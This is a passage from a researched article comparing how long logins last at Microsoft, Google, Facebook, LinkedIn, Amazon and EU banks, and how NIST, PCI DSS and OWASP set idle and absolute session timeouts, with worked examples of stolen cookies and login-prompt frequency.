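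Each exchange brings a new refresh token. In a single-page app, the new token keeps the old one's expiry time, as RFC 10017 requires. Microsoft doesn't say the same of other apps, so their 90 days appear to start again at each exchange. If so, the first formula above applies with *T* = 90. Someone who opened such an app at random times, once a month on average, would stay logged in for about 570 days, even though each access token would last no more than an hour or a day.

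Administrators of Azure AD B2C, Microsoft's login service for consumer websites, can set a firmer limit. According to Microsoft's *configure tokens*, they can choose a "Bounded" sliding window, which forces users to log in again after a set number of days, or one with "No expiry".

The 24-hour limit on single-page apps looks strict, but users may hardly notice it. Microsoft explains that the app must return to the sign-in page every 24 hours, but that users don't have to enter their credentials and usually see only a reload. The sign-in page recognises the browser by its own cookie. If the user answered yes when Entra asked whether to stay signed in, that cookie is persistent, and the login survives closing the browser. A single-page app may therefore depend on three lifetimes at once:

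| Credential | Default lifetime | What happens when it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Often one hour | The app exchanges its refresh token, without the user |
| Refresh token | 24 hours from the first one | The app returns to the sign-in page, usually without a password prompt |
| Sign-in page's cookie | Depends on the "stay signed in" choice and the employer's settings | The user has to log in |

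Only the value in the last row determines when the person next has to prove who they are. A forgotten laptop may stay logged in for weeks, even if each access token lasts only an hour.

Entra also departs from the rotation in RFC 9700 by not revoking the old refresh token when it issues a new one. Microsoft asks the app to delete the old token securely. The app's exchange of a token would not invalidate a thief's copy, so both could keep using their copies without presenting the revoked token that reuse detection relies on.

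Ending the login early therefore depends on revocation, and its effect varies with how the user logged in. For apps on the user's own device, Microsoft lists these outcomes, in which "other" means a login without a password:

| Event | Cookie, password login | Refresh token, password login | Cookie, other login | Refresh token, other login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Stays valid | Stays valid | Stays valid | Stays valid |
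| The user changes the password | Revoked | Revoked | Stays valid | Stays valid |
| An administrator resets the password in Entra's admin centre | Revoked | Revoked | Stays valid | Revoked |
| The user signs out through single sign-out | Revoked | Stays valid | Revoked | Stays valid |
| The user or an administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |

If someone who logs in with a security key changes their password after a security scare, the change ends none of their existing logins. Signing out ends the browser's cookie but leaves refresh tokens valid, although RFC 10017 recommends that logging out also invalidate the refresh tokens of browser-based apps. Of the events in the table, only explicitly revoking all refresh tokens ends every kind of login.

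## Email: Google's personal, workplace and administrator sessions

Google sets a different limit on how long a login lasts for each of four services, although one person may use them all in the same browser. Gmail provides email to individuals, and Google Workspace, a package of office software, provides it to employers and schools. Administrators manage a Workspace account on a website called the Admin console, and businesses rent computing power through Google Cloud.

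Suppose the owner of a small company signs in to all four in Chrome at 09:00 on Monday, 5 October 2026, visits each of them every day and never signs out:

| Service | Google's rule | Who can change it | Next login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin console | One hour | Nobody | Monday, 10:00 |
| Google Cloud | 16 hours by default | Administrators, from 1 to 24 hours | Tuesday, 01:00 |
| Workspace email in a browser | 14 days by default | Administrators with certain editions | 19 October, 09:00 |
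| Personal Gmail | Sign-in cookies last two years | Google | No fixed date |

The last row gives the lifetime of a cookie, while the other rows give the length of a session.

### The two-year sign-in cookies

Google states in its cookie policy that two of the cookies it uses to authenticate users, `SID` and `HSID`, last for two years. They hold signed and encrypted records of the account's ID and most recent sign-in time.

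Chrome limits cookie lifetimes to 400 days. If Google set a two-year cookie on 5 October 2026, Chrome would bring its expiry date forward from 5 October 2028 to 9 November 2027. The policy is compatible with this cap if its two-year figure refers to the lifetime Google requests. Safari had no such cap in 2023 and may keep the cookies for the full two years.

Google lists a two-year lifetime for `SID` and `HSID` but does not state in its policy whether it sets them again when the user returns. If it does, the cap would matter less, because each return could restart the two years. Google counts the lifetime of some other cookies from the latest visit. For example, `NID`, which stores preferences such as language, expires six months "from a user's last use".

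Google has renewed long-lived cookies before. Its preference cookies were once set to expire in 2038, but according to BetaNews' *Google Cookies Expire Sooner, If You Stop Visiting* (2007), the company replaced that date with a two-year period that restarted at each visit. If Google doesn't renew its sign-in cookies, even a daily Chrome user would lose them after 400 days.

Google's servers may also reject the cookies long before they expire, since the cookies record the sign-in time. Workspace accounts probably use the same cookies, and their web sessions end after 14 days by default. That limit doesn't apply to personal accounts. *Reauthenticating Google Workspace (Gmail) Accounts*, a help page from the browser company Wavebox, says the two-weekly login prompt doesn't affect addresses ending in gmail.com.

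### What ends a personal session early

When a user changes their password, Google signs them out everywhere except on devices they use to verify sign-ins, on some devices with third-party apps that have access to the account, and on home devices that have access to it.

Someone who changes a password after a suspected theft therefore still has to check which apps can reach the account. Android Central's *How to completely reset your Google login across every device* covers this separately. In its instructions, the user first clicks "Sign out of all other web sessions", which leaves only the current browser logged in, then removes access for each unwanted app and device, and finally cancels any app passwords.

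Google also asks for fresh proof of identity during a live session. According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, users must verify themselves before they change the password, view saved passwords, turn on 2-Step Verification (a second proof of identity at login), view their saved activity or download their data. This resembles Miller's distinction between remembered and fully authenticated users. A thief with a live session would have to pass this check before exporting the whole account, but could still read the inbox one email at a time, because opening a message isn't on the list.

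Microsoft is less specific about Outlook.com, its personal email service. Microsoft's *Avoid staying signed in on a public computer* warns that a browser "will probably remember your sign in information" but doesn't state for how long. An earlier version of the page said that from February 2025 users would stay signed in automatically unless they signed out or used private browsing. Microsoft then withdrew the plan and called the notice a mistake, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Won’t Keep Users of its Services Signed in Automatically in February*. The change would have been riskiest for people who check their email on a library computer, because they would have had to remember to sign out.

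### Fourteen days in Workspace

Since at least 2018, Google has by default signed workplace users out of its web services after 14 days. In March 2018, Google (2018) let administrators of some editions choose other durations, such as four hours, seven days or "infinite". It explained that companies whose staff open work data outside the company network may want shorter sessions, while others may prefer to spare their users repeated password prompts. The default is still 14 days, and administrators can still choose sessions that never expire. Google publishes short instructions for doing this.

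Google's session period isn't extended when the user is active, unlike the 14-day period in ASP.NET Core. Google signs the user out when the period ends, so even a daily visitor would log in about 26 times a year.

One customer's experience supports this reading. In *Google Session Length Darkness*, Tommie complained that his two-user company's account kept asking him to log in, while his private Gmail account rarely did. He measured the interval between prompts at exactly two weeks, which suggests an absolute timeout rather than an idle one. However, this is one person's report, and he doesn't explain how he measured the interval.

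When Tommie tried to change the setting, the page returned an error. Google's support staff eventually told him that his edition, Business Standard, has a fixed duration of 14 days. Google offers the control in these editions:

- Business Plus and the older G Suite Business
- Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and Enterprise Essentials Plus
- Frontline Standard and Frontline Plus
- Education Fundamentals, Education Standard and Education Plus
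- Cloud Identity Premium, which manages user accounts

Tommie suspected that Google was annoying small customers into buying a more expensive plan. Short sessions can also lead people to choose weaker passwords. Tommie expected to replace his strong password with one that was easier to remember, since he now had to type it so often.

Some organisations want sessions far shorter than 14 days. In version 0.5 of its *Google Common Controls*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US civilian agencies, required a new Workspace login after 12 hours. Its main reasons were that a shorter session may limit what a thief can do with a stolen login and that it keeps people from leaving themselves logged in on unattended devices. CISA also objected to sessions that never expire, because they let a user avoid 2-Step Verification on the same device indefinitely.

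Even when users must log in regularly, they may not have to repeat the second verification step. When Google introduced the setting in 2018, users could tick "Remember this computer" to skip that step at later logins, even after signing out. Administrators could remove this option, but it was available by default. In a browser with the box ticked, the login after two weeks might require only a password, which the browser may have saved.

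### Where the Workspace limit doesn't reach

According to Google, when an administrator shortens the session limit, the previous limit still applies to existing logins until the user signs out and back in. If that limit was "never", a user who doesn't sign out could keep the old session indefinitely. The administrator can end it by resetting the user's sign-in cookies, but only for one user at a time.

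Phones are a larger gap, because the administrator can't set a session length for Google's own mobile apps. A login to the Gmail app lasts until something such as a password reset requires a new one. In Chrome on a phone, the Workspace limit applies only when the user isn't signed in to the browser, although it works normally in mobile Safari and Firefox. An employee whose desktop session has ended can therefore often keep reading the same inbox on a phone. The limit also doesn't cover apps that connect through OAuth, and ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, has its own setting.

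Many employers have their staff log in to Google through another company's service, such as Okta. If that service's session is still valid when the Google session expires, Google may start a new one without asking for anything, and the user may not notice. Google therefore tells administrators to make the other company's session expire first. Otherwise that session determines how long the user stays logged in, much as the sign-in page's cookie does for Microsoft's single-page apps.

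If a video meeting starts within two hours of a session's scheduled end, Google makes the user log in again before the meeting, presumably so that the session doesn't end during it.

### One hour in the Admin console

Administrators have to log in to the Admin console again after an hour, and Google doesn't let them change that. They use the same console to set everyone else's session length, and they can set a company's email sessions never to expire.

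The one-hour limit applies only to the admin console. By noon on that Monday, the company owner in the example would need to log in again to manage staff accounts, but both inboxes would still be open. A browser agent in the same profile could read the owner's email and send messages from either address, and would see a login prompt only when it opened the console.

### Google Cloud's separate clock

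Google Cloud sessions used to last indefinitely for some customers. In March 2023, *Introducing time-bound Session Length defaults to improve your security posture* (Winstead, 2023) announced a 16-hour default for existing customers, including those whose setting was "Never Expire". Google's *Improving your security with shorter Session Length defaults* (2023) explained that the company wanted to stop customers from granting endless access by mistake. Administrators could still change the limit or turn it off. Google has since applied the default to many accounts, according to Google Cloud's *Control session length*.

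The limit runs from login, regardless of activity. Administrators can set it from 1 to 24 hours and choose whether the new login requires a password or a physical security key. With the 16-hour default, someone who signs in at 09:00 loses access at 01:00 and must log in again the next morning. Companies can also set tighter limits for individual applications. Google Cloud's *Configure session controls for reauthentication* gives an example that requires a new login every 18 hours in general, and a security key every two hours for one sensitive application.

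The limit also applies outside the browser, to command-line tools and other companies' apps that have access to Google Cloud. Google Cloud notes that some of these tools store login tokens unencrypted on disk, which makes a short session more valuable.

A fixed limit can interrupt software that runs unattended. Supermetrics, which copies business data into spreadsheets, found that its scheduled updates stopped when a customer's login expired. It told customers to add it to their list of trusted apps, which administrators can exempt from the limit. Winstead had described this option for such programs. The exemption keeps the updates running, but it gives the longest access to software that nobody is watching as it runs.

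### Who chooses the length, and who bears the loss

The limits are shortest where a stolen login could do the most damage. CISA says a compromised administrator account could have "catastrophic impacts" on an organisation, and some administrators can change every user's password. Google limits administrator sessions to one hour. A stolen employee session exposes an employer's email and files, and the employer can often decide how much of that risk to accept by setting the session length. A 12-hour limit protects the employer but makes its staff sign in more often.

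In a personal account, the same person has the convenience of a long session and suffers the loss if someone steals it, but Google sets the length, and the user can only end the session sooner. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients*, a 2019 blog post, defends this arrangement by contrasting companies, whose users may handle sensitive data, with typical consumers, for whom it says keeping a session open carries limited risk. This seems to understate the risk for email, because many sites send their password-reset links there, and whoever controls the inbox can use them to take over those accounts.

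The size of the possible loss doesn't explain all of Google's choices either. A Workspace user who is signed out of email after 14 days in a desktop browser stays signed in on a phone, though the same messages are at risk. Companies on Business Plus can shorten their sessions, but those on Business Standard can't, however sensitive their email is. Google also moved its Cloud customers away from sessions that never expire, yet still offers such sessions for workplace email. Convenience on phones and the way Google divides its product into editions probably explain more of these differences than any estimate of risk.

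## Social networks and shops: Facebook, LinkedIn and Amazon

Facebook's login page used to have a "keep me logged in" box that let users choose between a short login and a long one. Over about eight years, Facebook lengthened the long login from 30 days to a year, and the short one seems to have disappeared. These changes are easier to trace than those at most companies because regulators in Ireland and Belgium commissioned technical studies of Facebook's cookies.

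### The "keep me logged in" box

In 2012 a consultancy, FTR Solutions, examined Facebook's cookies for the Irish Data Protection Commissioner's second audit of Facebook Ireland. Two cookies carried the login. `c_user` held the user's account number, and `xs` held a session number, a secret, an optional security flag and what appeared to be the time of login. An account number isn't secret, so the secret in `xs` presumably proved the login.

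If the user ticked the box, these cookies were persistent and `c_user` expired after 30 days of inactivity. If not, they were session-only.

Facebook refreshed the login cookies roughly once an hour, so in practice almost every visit restarted the 30 days, as under sliding expiration.

If the same user logged in to Facebook from the same computer three times in a row without logging out, Facebook ticked the box to stay logged in by default at the next login. A cookie called `lu`, which lasted two years, stored the count, the last user's account number and whether anyone had ticked or cleared the box by hand. A choice made by hand always overrode the default.

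Suppose Anna closes her browser every evening without logging out of Facebook. She types her password on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and on Thursday the box for staying logged in is already ticked. Unless she notices and clears it, she gets a 30-day login she didn't ask for. On a library computer, the count would rarely reach three because it restarts when a different person logs in. But Facebook couldn't tell an office computer that Anna used three days in a row from her own laptop.

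Facebook was aware of this risk. Pinsent Masons' *Facebook refutes cookie tracking claims* quotes a Facebook statement that listed "identifying shared computers to discourage the use of 'keep me logged in'" among the purposes of the cookies it kept after logout.

### From 30 days to a year

In 2015, Facebook users could still choose whether to stay logged in. According to KU Leuven's *Facebook Tracking Through Social Plug-ins*, a study for the Belgian Privacy Commission, the login cookie lasted one month if they ticked the box to stay logged in, and otherwise until the end of the browser session.

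Dimova, Franken and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Cookie-based Tracking on Facebook*, compared that study with three later ones. They created test accounts, logged in from clean virtual machines in Belgium, and recorded every change to Facebook's cookies with a browser extension. They found that `c_user` expired after 90 days in 2018 and after one year in 2022.

Facebook's published policies help date the second increase. The April 2018 revision of its *Cookies & Other Storage Technologies* said that cookies save people from logging in repeatedly but gave no lifetime for them. A version archived on 18 December 2020 said that `c_user` and `xs` had "a lifespan of 365 days".

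| Date | Login cookie | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 30 days after the last activity, or until the browser closes | Audit of the site |
| March 2015 | One month, or until the browser closes | Study for the Belgian regulator |
| June and July 2018 | 90 days | Measurement |
| December 2020 | 365 days | Facebook's policy |
| January and February 2022 | One year | Measurement, and Meta's policy |

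The increase from 90 days to a year therefore came between July 2018 and December 2020. The earlier increase, to 90 days, came between March 2015 and July 2018. A less important cookie, `csm`, which had to do with encrypted connections, may narrow that range. Its lifetime also depended on the box in 2015, and Dimova and colleagues found that it lasted 90 days in measurements that ended in February 2017. If Facebook changed its login cookies at the same time as `csm`, it had tripled their lifetime by February 2017.

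Meta's *Cookies and other storage technologies* (2022) repeated the 365-day figure, and measurements that began a week later matched it. Most of the evidence since then is second-hand. Meta's *Cookies Policy* (2023) took effect in December 2023, and text with the same wording on the website of an unrelated company, Javoy Plantes, gives 365 days. In July 2026, toolongdidntread's *Cookies Policy* (2026) recorded a Meta policy, last revised in October 2022, that also gives 365 days.

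The box has probably gone, or at least no longer affects these cookies. Dimova and colleagues noted its effect only for 2015 in their list of cookies, and the policies that state a lifetime give 365 days, with no exception for people who want a short login. If so, someone who doesn't want to stay logged in to Facebook overnight would have to log out, clear the cookies or use a private window.

Meta's servers may end the session before the year is up. But if Meta still renews the cookies as often as Facebook did in 2012, each visit extends them to a year from that date.

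Facebook also sets a cookie called `datr`, which identifies the browser for two years and outlasts the login. It doesn't give access to an account, so using its lifetime to estimate how long logins last would give too high a figure. Meta uses it to recognise browsers in which a user has logged in before. After a session ends, a new login from the same browser profile may look less suspicious than one from an unfamiliar computer, even if a different person is logging in.

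### LinkedIn's one-year cookie in 2011

When Facebook's cookie lasted 30 days, LinkedIn was already using one that expired a year after LinkedIn created it. The cookie, `LEO_AUTH_TOKEN`, gave access to the user's account. Rishi Narang, an independent security researcher, criticised it on his blog on 21 May 2011.

Fox Business' *LinkedIn Site Has Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Narang told Reuters in an interview that most commercial sites would set login cookies to expire within 24 hours. That seems too short as a general rule, given Facebook's 30 days. He made a better point about consent, which was that Google offered logins lasting several weeks but asked the user first.

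The cookie was also easy to copy. LinkedIn encrypted the login but not the later requests that carried the cookie, so anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could capture it with widely available tools. According to Softpedia (2011), LinkedIn also left the cookie in the browser when a user logged out, and a public computer could have held tens or hundreds of these cookies. Facebook handled logout better. FTR Solutions described code that ran on every request to Facebook and, once a user had logged out, removed any cookies that only made sense for a logged-in user.

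Narang found four valid cookies, some of them months old, on LinkedIn's own developer forum, where users had posted them while asking technical questions. He loaded them into his browser and opened the four accounts. He said the owners would have logged in and out many times since posting them, which is likely, though he had no obvious way to check. If he was right, logging out didn't revoke the session on LinkedIn's servers either, and the owner had no simple way to end it.

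### What a new password did

News reports disagreed about whether changing the password would end a stolen login:

- ITPro's *LinkedIn cookies compromise user accounts* quoted Narang as saying that the old cookie stayed valid even after the user changed "the password and all settings".
- International Business Times reported that the cookie worked until the user changed the password.
- eWeek's *LinkedIn Cookie Flaw Lets Attackers Login* (2011) reported that users could end it by changing the password and logging out.

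A longer quotation in Out-Law News' *Security researcher claims LinkedIn details are insecure* probably explains the difference between the ITPro and eWeek accounts. Narang said the old cookie stayed valid after the password was changed but expired once the user logged in with the new one. On that reading, ITPro describes only the password change, while eWeek describes a user who logs out and so has to log in again.

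A one-year cookie gives people little reason to log in again. Suppose a thief copies Anna's cookie on 1 March, and she becomes suspicious and changes her password on 10 March. If LinkedIn keeps her logged in, she may not see the login form again until her own cookie expires, and the thief can use the account until then or until the stolen cookie expires. LinkedIn advised members who suspected a break-in to change their passwords immediately. According to Narang, they also needed to log out and back in.

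Anna would have had trouble noticing the thief. Narang complained that LinkedIn, unlike Gmail, didn't show users a list of the internet addresses used to access their account.

### Ninety days, and later a year

LinkedIn at first declined to answer Reuters' questions about the one-year expiry. By 24 May it had announced that it would cut the cookie's lifetime from 12 months to 90 days and let members turn on encryption across the whole site. International Business Times reported that LinkedIn had already made the cut, but in the statement Softpedia quoted, it was still a plan.

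Encryption would stop someone on the same Wi-Fi network from reading the cookie, but it wouldn't stop malware from copying it from the user's computer. A shorter lifetime would help in that case, provided LinkedIn enforced it on its servers and didn't just change the cookie's expiry date.

LinkedIn seems to have returned to a one-year login cookie since then. The cookie is now called `li_at`, and a GitHub user cites LinkedIn's own cookie table for its lifetime of one year. DoodleLearning's list of cookies that visitors to its site may receive gives the same lifetime for LinkedIn's `bscookie`. That cookie records that a logged-in user has passed two-factor authentication, so it may let the same browser skip the second step at a later login.

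The GitHub user complained, however, that `li_at` had stopped working after 15 minutes. The cause is unclear from the post. LinkedIn may have detected a program using the cookie and ended the session, or the program may have made a mistake. This is a single undated complaint, but it illustrates how a session can end long before the cookie's stated lifetime is up.

The help page of X, formerly Twitter, lists keeping people logged in as its first use of cookies and says that X limits cookie lifetimes to 13 months "in certain areas". That limit covers all kinds of cookies, and the login cookie may expire well before it. DoodleLearning also lists a 13-month Twitter cookie "for Authentication", but the cookie's name, `guest_id`, suggests that it identifies visitors who haven't logged in.

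### Amazon and the returning customer

A shop's customers may return only a few times a year, so a login that expired quickly would make many of them type a password at every visit.

Amazon offers to keep customers signed in. While the login is valid, a customer can look up past orders and pay with a saved card, unless Amazon asks for the password first. Miller's rule for remembered users would require the password before every purchase.

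Under a milder rule, the shop would ask for the password only when the goods are going to a new address. That would make a stolen login less profitable, since a thief without the password could only send goods to addresses the owner already uses. It would not prevent unwanted orders to the customer's own home, such as one a browser agent places by mistake.

### Why sites keep people logged in

LinkedIn came close to stating the commercial reason in 2011, when it described its 90-day cookie as a balance between security and "a great site experience". It didn't say how many visits it loses to login forms, but we can estimate how often people would see one with the model used earlier for sliding sessions. If someone visits *r* times a day on average and the idle limit is *T* days, the share of return visits that begin with a login form is e^(−rT).

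Facebook's three cookie lifetimes give these shares:

| Average time between visits | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | 365-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.4% | Almost none | Almost none |
| One month | 37% | 5% | Almost none |
| Two months | 61% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Six months | 85% | 61% | 14% |

A longer limit makes almost no difference to people who visit every week, because they rarely saw the login form under the shorter one. The gain comes from occasional visitors, who are also the most likely to have forgotten their passwords. If one in ten people gave up at the form (an invented figure), a site would lose 8.5% of return visits by people who come twice a year with a 30-day limit, and 1.4% with a 365-day limit.

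A shop can also avoid that loss by letting people buy as guests. A social network can't show someone a personal feed without knowing who they are, so a visitor who gives up at the form sees neither the feed nor the advertisements in it. FTR Solutions described how a visit could lead to an advertising bid at Facebook in 2012. When a user opened the site, Facebook notified an advertising partner that had seen the same browser elsewhere, and the partner could bid to show that person an advertisement.

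Facebook could have a second motive for keeping people logged in, because its login cookies also reach it from other websites. Dimova and colleagues found in 2022 that Facebook had set `c_user` and `xs` so that browsers could send them whenever a page on another site included one of its buttons or tracking scripts. While someone is logged in, requests for that content include their account number. Earlier studies had found such content on about a third of top websites.

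Tracking people on other websites is a less convincing reason for Facebook's long logins than sparing occasional visitors the login form, because Facebook didn't need a live login to recognise people. In 2015, KU Leuven researchers found that browsers kept sending an advertising cookie, `fr`, after the user had logged out or even deactivated the account. The cookie contained the account number in encrypted form and lasted three months, so a longer login added little to what Facebook could learn from other websites.

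## Banks and the standards that ask for short sessions

Facebook and Google can decide how long a login lasts, but banks in the European Union have less choice. If a customer logs in with full security checks and then does nothing for five minutes, the bank must end the session. Standards bodies also ask for short sessions, mainly in government and at companies that handle card payments. People disagree about how much the shortest limits help.

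### Five idle minutes at a European bank

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) limits how long a customer can be inactive after logging in with strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). The "maximum time without activity by the payer" is five minutes, though a bank may choose a shorter limit.

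The five-minute limit is an idle timeout. The article that sets it has no absolute timeout, so a customer who clicks something every four minutes could stay logged in all day unless the bank adds its own limit. The wording refers to activity by the payer, but the bank's server can detect that activity only through requests, so a browser agent could probably keep the session alive too.

A live session doesn't by itself let anyone send money freely. The customer normally has to approve each payment separately, with a code that works only for that amount and that payee. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The European Commission lets banks skip this approval for some payments:

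- payments to people on a list of trusted payees, which the customer can create or change only with strong authentication
- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee
- transfers between the customer's own accounts at the same bank
- online payments of up to €30, as long as earlier ones since the last strong authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five
- payments that the bank's fraud monitoring rates as low-risk, up to set amounts

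At a bank that uses these exemptions, a browser agent that misread its instructions could move all of Anna's savings into her current account, but it would generally need her to approve a large payment to a stranger, for example on her phone.

### Balances for 180 days

Banks may also skip strong authentication when customers look only at their balances and payments from the last 90 days. They may do this for 180 days after the last strong authentication, but not on a customer's first visit. The 180-day limit was 90 days until the Commission amended the regulation in 2022.

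Suppose Anna passes both checks on 1 March 2026 and looks at her balance. Her bank is allowed to keep showing it to her until 28 August without requiring both checks again. The Commission doesn't specify what the bank should ask for instead, so one bank may require a password while another accepts less.

The five-minute limit doesn't apply to these visits. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps banks and national supervisors interpret the rules, confirmed this in *Accessing payment account online in web browser shall exceed not 5 minutes*, though it suggested that banks might still want an automatic timeout. As a result, Anna's session on 1 March has to end after five idle minutes even if she only looks at her balance, but on 2 March she can look at the same balance with no such limit.

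The exemption is looser than Miller's rule for remembered users, which also barred them from seeing personal information. Three months of bank payments can show where someone works, what rent they pay and which clinic they visit. Anyone using Anna's browser, including an agent, might be able to see those payments long after she last passed both checks.

### Two attempts to get more time

A bank told the European Banking Authority (EBA) that a five-minute limit was impractical for share trading, because customers watched prices for longer than that and wanted to buy without logging in again. The bank asked whether it could close only the payment functions and leave trading open, with the available balance on the screen. The EBA addressed the balance but not whether trading could continue.

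Another company, a payment provider, raised its inactivity limit from five minutes to 20. The Central Bank of Hungary found this during an inspection, according to the European Banking Authority's *Secure corporate payment processes and protocols and inactivity time period*. The provider relied on an exemption for payment systems that only businesses can use. The EBA replied that a limit above five minutes is acceptable only if the provider adds other security measures to compensate.

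### The law that will replace these rules

The EU is replacing the payments directive behind these rules. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote. If Parliament approves the text, most of it will apply from late 2028 or 2029.

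The articles on authentication in the Council of the EU's April compromise text (2026) set no limit in minutes. Banks would still have to require strong authentication when customers access their accounts online, but the EBA would draft technical standards covering the details and exemptions within a year of the law's entry into force. It could therefore keep the five-minute limit or replace it.

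The 180-day period appears in the new text for services such as budgeting apps that read bank accounts on a customer's behalf. Under the current rules, the bank repeats strong authentication for such an app after 180 days. Under the new rules, the bank would require it only at the app's first access, unless it suspected fraud, and the app's provider would handle later checks.

### NIST, PCI DSS and OWASP

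The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for logins to US government services, which other organisations can adopt voluntarily. The current version of the rules, revision 4, replaced *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, on 1 August 2025. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* describes three levels of login. Level 1 accepts a password alone, level 2 requires two kinds of proof, and level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device. Federal agencies must use at least level 2 when they make personal information available online.

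The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, version 4.0.1, 2024) applies to organisations that handle card data. Under requirement 8.2.8, users must log in again after 15 idle minutes, according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *If a user session has been idle for more than 15 minutes*.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free security advice for developers, and NIST's *Session Management* refers readers to it. OWASP's suggested limits on session length depend on how much damage a stolen session could do.

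| Rule | Idle timeout | Absolute timeout | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment accounts, after strong authentication | 5 minutes, required | None | Banks and other payment companies in the EU |
| NIST level 1 | Optional | Some limit required, at most 30 days recommended | US federal agencies |
| NIST level 2 | At most 1 hour, recommended | Some limit required, at most 24 hours recommended | US federal agencies |
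| NIST level 3 | At most 15 minutes, recommended | At most 12 hours, required | US federal agencies |
| PCI DSS 8.2.8 | 15 minutes, required | None | Organisations that handle card data, for their staff, administrators and contractors |
| OWASP, high-value applications | 2 to 5 minutes, suggested | 4 to 8 hours if staff use the application all day | Nobody |
| OWASP, low-risk applications | 15 to 30 minutes, suggested | 4 to 8 hours if staff use the application all day | Nobody |

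NIST's full text makes the 12-hour limit at level 3 mandatory. The summary labels all the time limits "recommended", but it isn't binding.

The PCI DSS limit doesn't cover shoppers. The PCI Security Standards Council explained in *What is meant by “non-consumer users” in PCI DSS Requirement 8?* (2014) that the standard's login requirements exclude cardholders. A clerk who can look up card numbers in a shop's system has to log in again after 15 idle minutes, but a customer who has saved a card with the same shop can stay logged in for months.

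Even at level 1, NIST is stricter than most consumer sites because it requires every session to have an absolute timeout. A login that lasts as long as the user keeps visiting would break its rules. Miller's remember-me token would too, because NIST forbids services to accept a "remember my browser" cookie in place of a login. The one exception is at level 2, where a user whose session has passed its idle timeout but not its absolute timeout can resume it with just a password or a fingerprint, together with the secret already in the browser. Google's two-week Workspace sessions would fit level 1 but exceed the recommended limit for level 2.

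NIST has also loosened its time limits. An earlier version of its guidelines, preserved in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required users at assurance level 2 to log in again after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes without activity. Revision 4 doubled these limits to 24 hours and one hour, and made them recommendations.

### What the limits are meant to stop

The standards bodies were mainly concerned about unattended computers. NIST wants services to check periodically that the user "has not walked away without logging out". An older edition of NIST's *Session Management*, written for revision 3, describes the risk that a device leaves its user's control and an attacker gets hold of it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the purpose of PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.8* gives the same reason for the 15-minute limit.

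The council adds that the limit isn't meant to stop legitimate work on an unattended computer. An employee can start a program, lock the screen and leave the program running. One way to comply is a screensaver that starts after 15 idle minutes and asks for the password. The requirement would presumably also allow a browser agent to keep working behind the locked screen, with all its logins intact.

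Locking the screen doesn't stop a thief who has copied a cookie, because the thief uses it on another computer. The US agency CISA mentioned stolen logins when it asked for 12-hour Google Workspace sessions. How much a short session helps depends on when the thief uses the cookie and which kind of limit the site applies.

### A cookie copied at noon

Suppose Anna logs in to a site at 09:00 on Monday. At 12:00, she makes her last request of the day, and malware copies her session cookie at the same moment. She closes her laptop without logging out, and nobody revokes the session.

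| What the thief does | 15-minute idle limit | 24-hour absolute limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the account at 12:05 and downloads what is there in ten minutes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Opens it at 12:05, then has a script load a page every ten minutes | Keeps access indefinitely | Loses access on Tuesday at 09:00 | Keeps access indefinitely |
| First tries the cookie at 18:00 | Fails, because the session ended at 12:15 | Gets in until Tuesday at 09:00 | Gets in |
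| First tries it a week later | Fails | Fails | Gets in |

Critics of short sessions are right that none of the limits stops a thief who uses a stolen cookie immediately, and that a simple script defeats an idle limit. But short sessions can stop thieves who wait, as supporters argue. Malware may collect cookies from thousands of computers, and a 15-minute session would have ended hours before a thief sorted through them that evening or sold them.

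If Anna works on the site until 17:00, her requests keep the session alive for the thief too. A thief who waits until 16:00 can still get in despite the 15-minute limit, and the stolen cookie remains usable until 17:15. An idle limit therefore gives less protection on a site that people keep open all day, such as email, than on one where they do one thing and leave. Most people probably visit their bank's site briefly, so a very short limit is more worthwhile there.

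With both limits, the thief would have to start by 12:15 and would lose access by Tuesday morning. That could still leave almost 21 hours, plenty of time to read an inbox. The per-payment approval at EU banks works better against a quick thief because it is required no matter how recently the session began. Hardware-bound keys are another defense against copied cookies.

NIST also lets services monitor a session for signs of fraud and recommends that they end it, ask for a new login or alert support staff if they find any. Monitoring could catch even the first thief, but only if the thief behaved differently from Anna. It also requires collecting data about how people normally behave, and NIST tells services to assess the privacy risks first.

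If Anna leaves her computer open at noon, a colleague who sits down at 12:10 can use the site, and each click restarts the 15-minute timer. If nobody uses it until 12:20, the colleague finds a login form. A screen lock, if Anna has turned it on, would protect every site at once and spare her the extra logins.

### The cost of frequent prompts

The number of extra logins rises steeply as the idle limit gets shorter. Suppose an employee visits an internal site at random times, averaging six visits an hour over an eight-hour day. The share of visits that begin with a login form is e^(−rT), the same formula used for Facebook's limits.

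| Idle limit | Visits that begin with a login form | Login forms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61% | 29 a day |
| 15 minutes | 22% | 11 a day |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 2 a day |
| 1 hour | 0.25% | One every eight working days |

NIST's increase of the level 2 limit from 30 minutes to an hour would have spared this employee nearly all of these interruptions, but it would also have given a passer-by another half-hour to use an abandoned computer. The change would make almost no difference to someone who visits the site twice a day, because the session would expire between visits under either limit.

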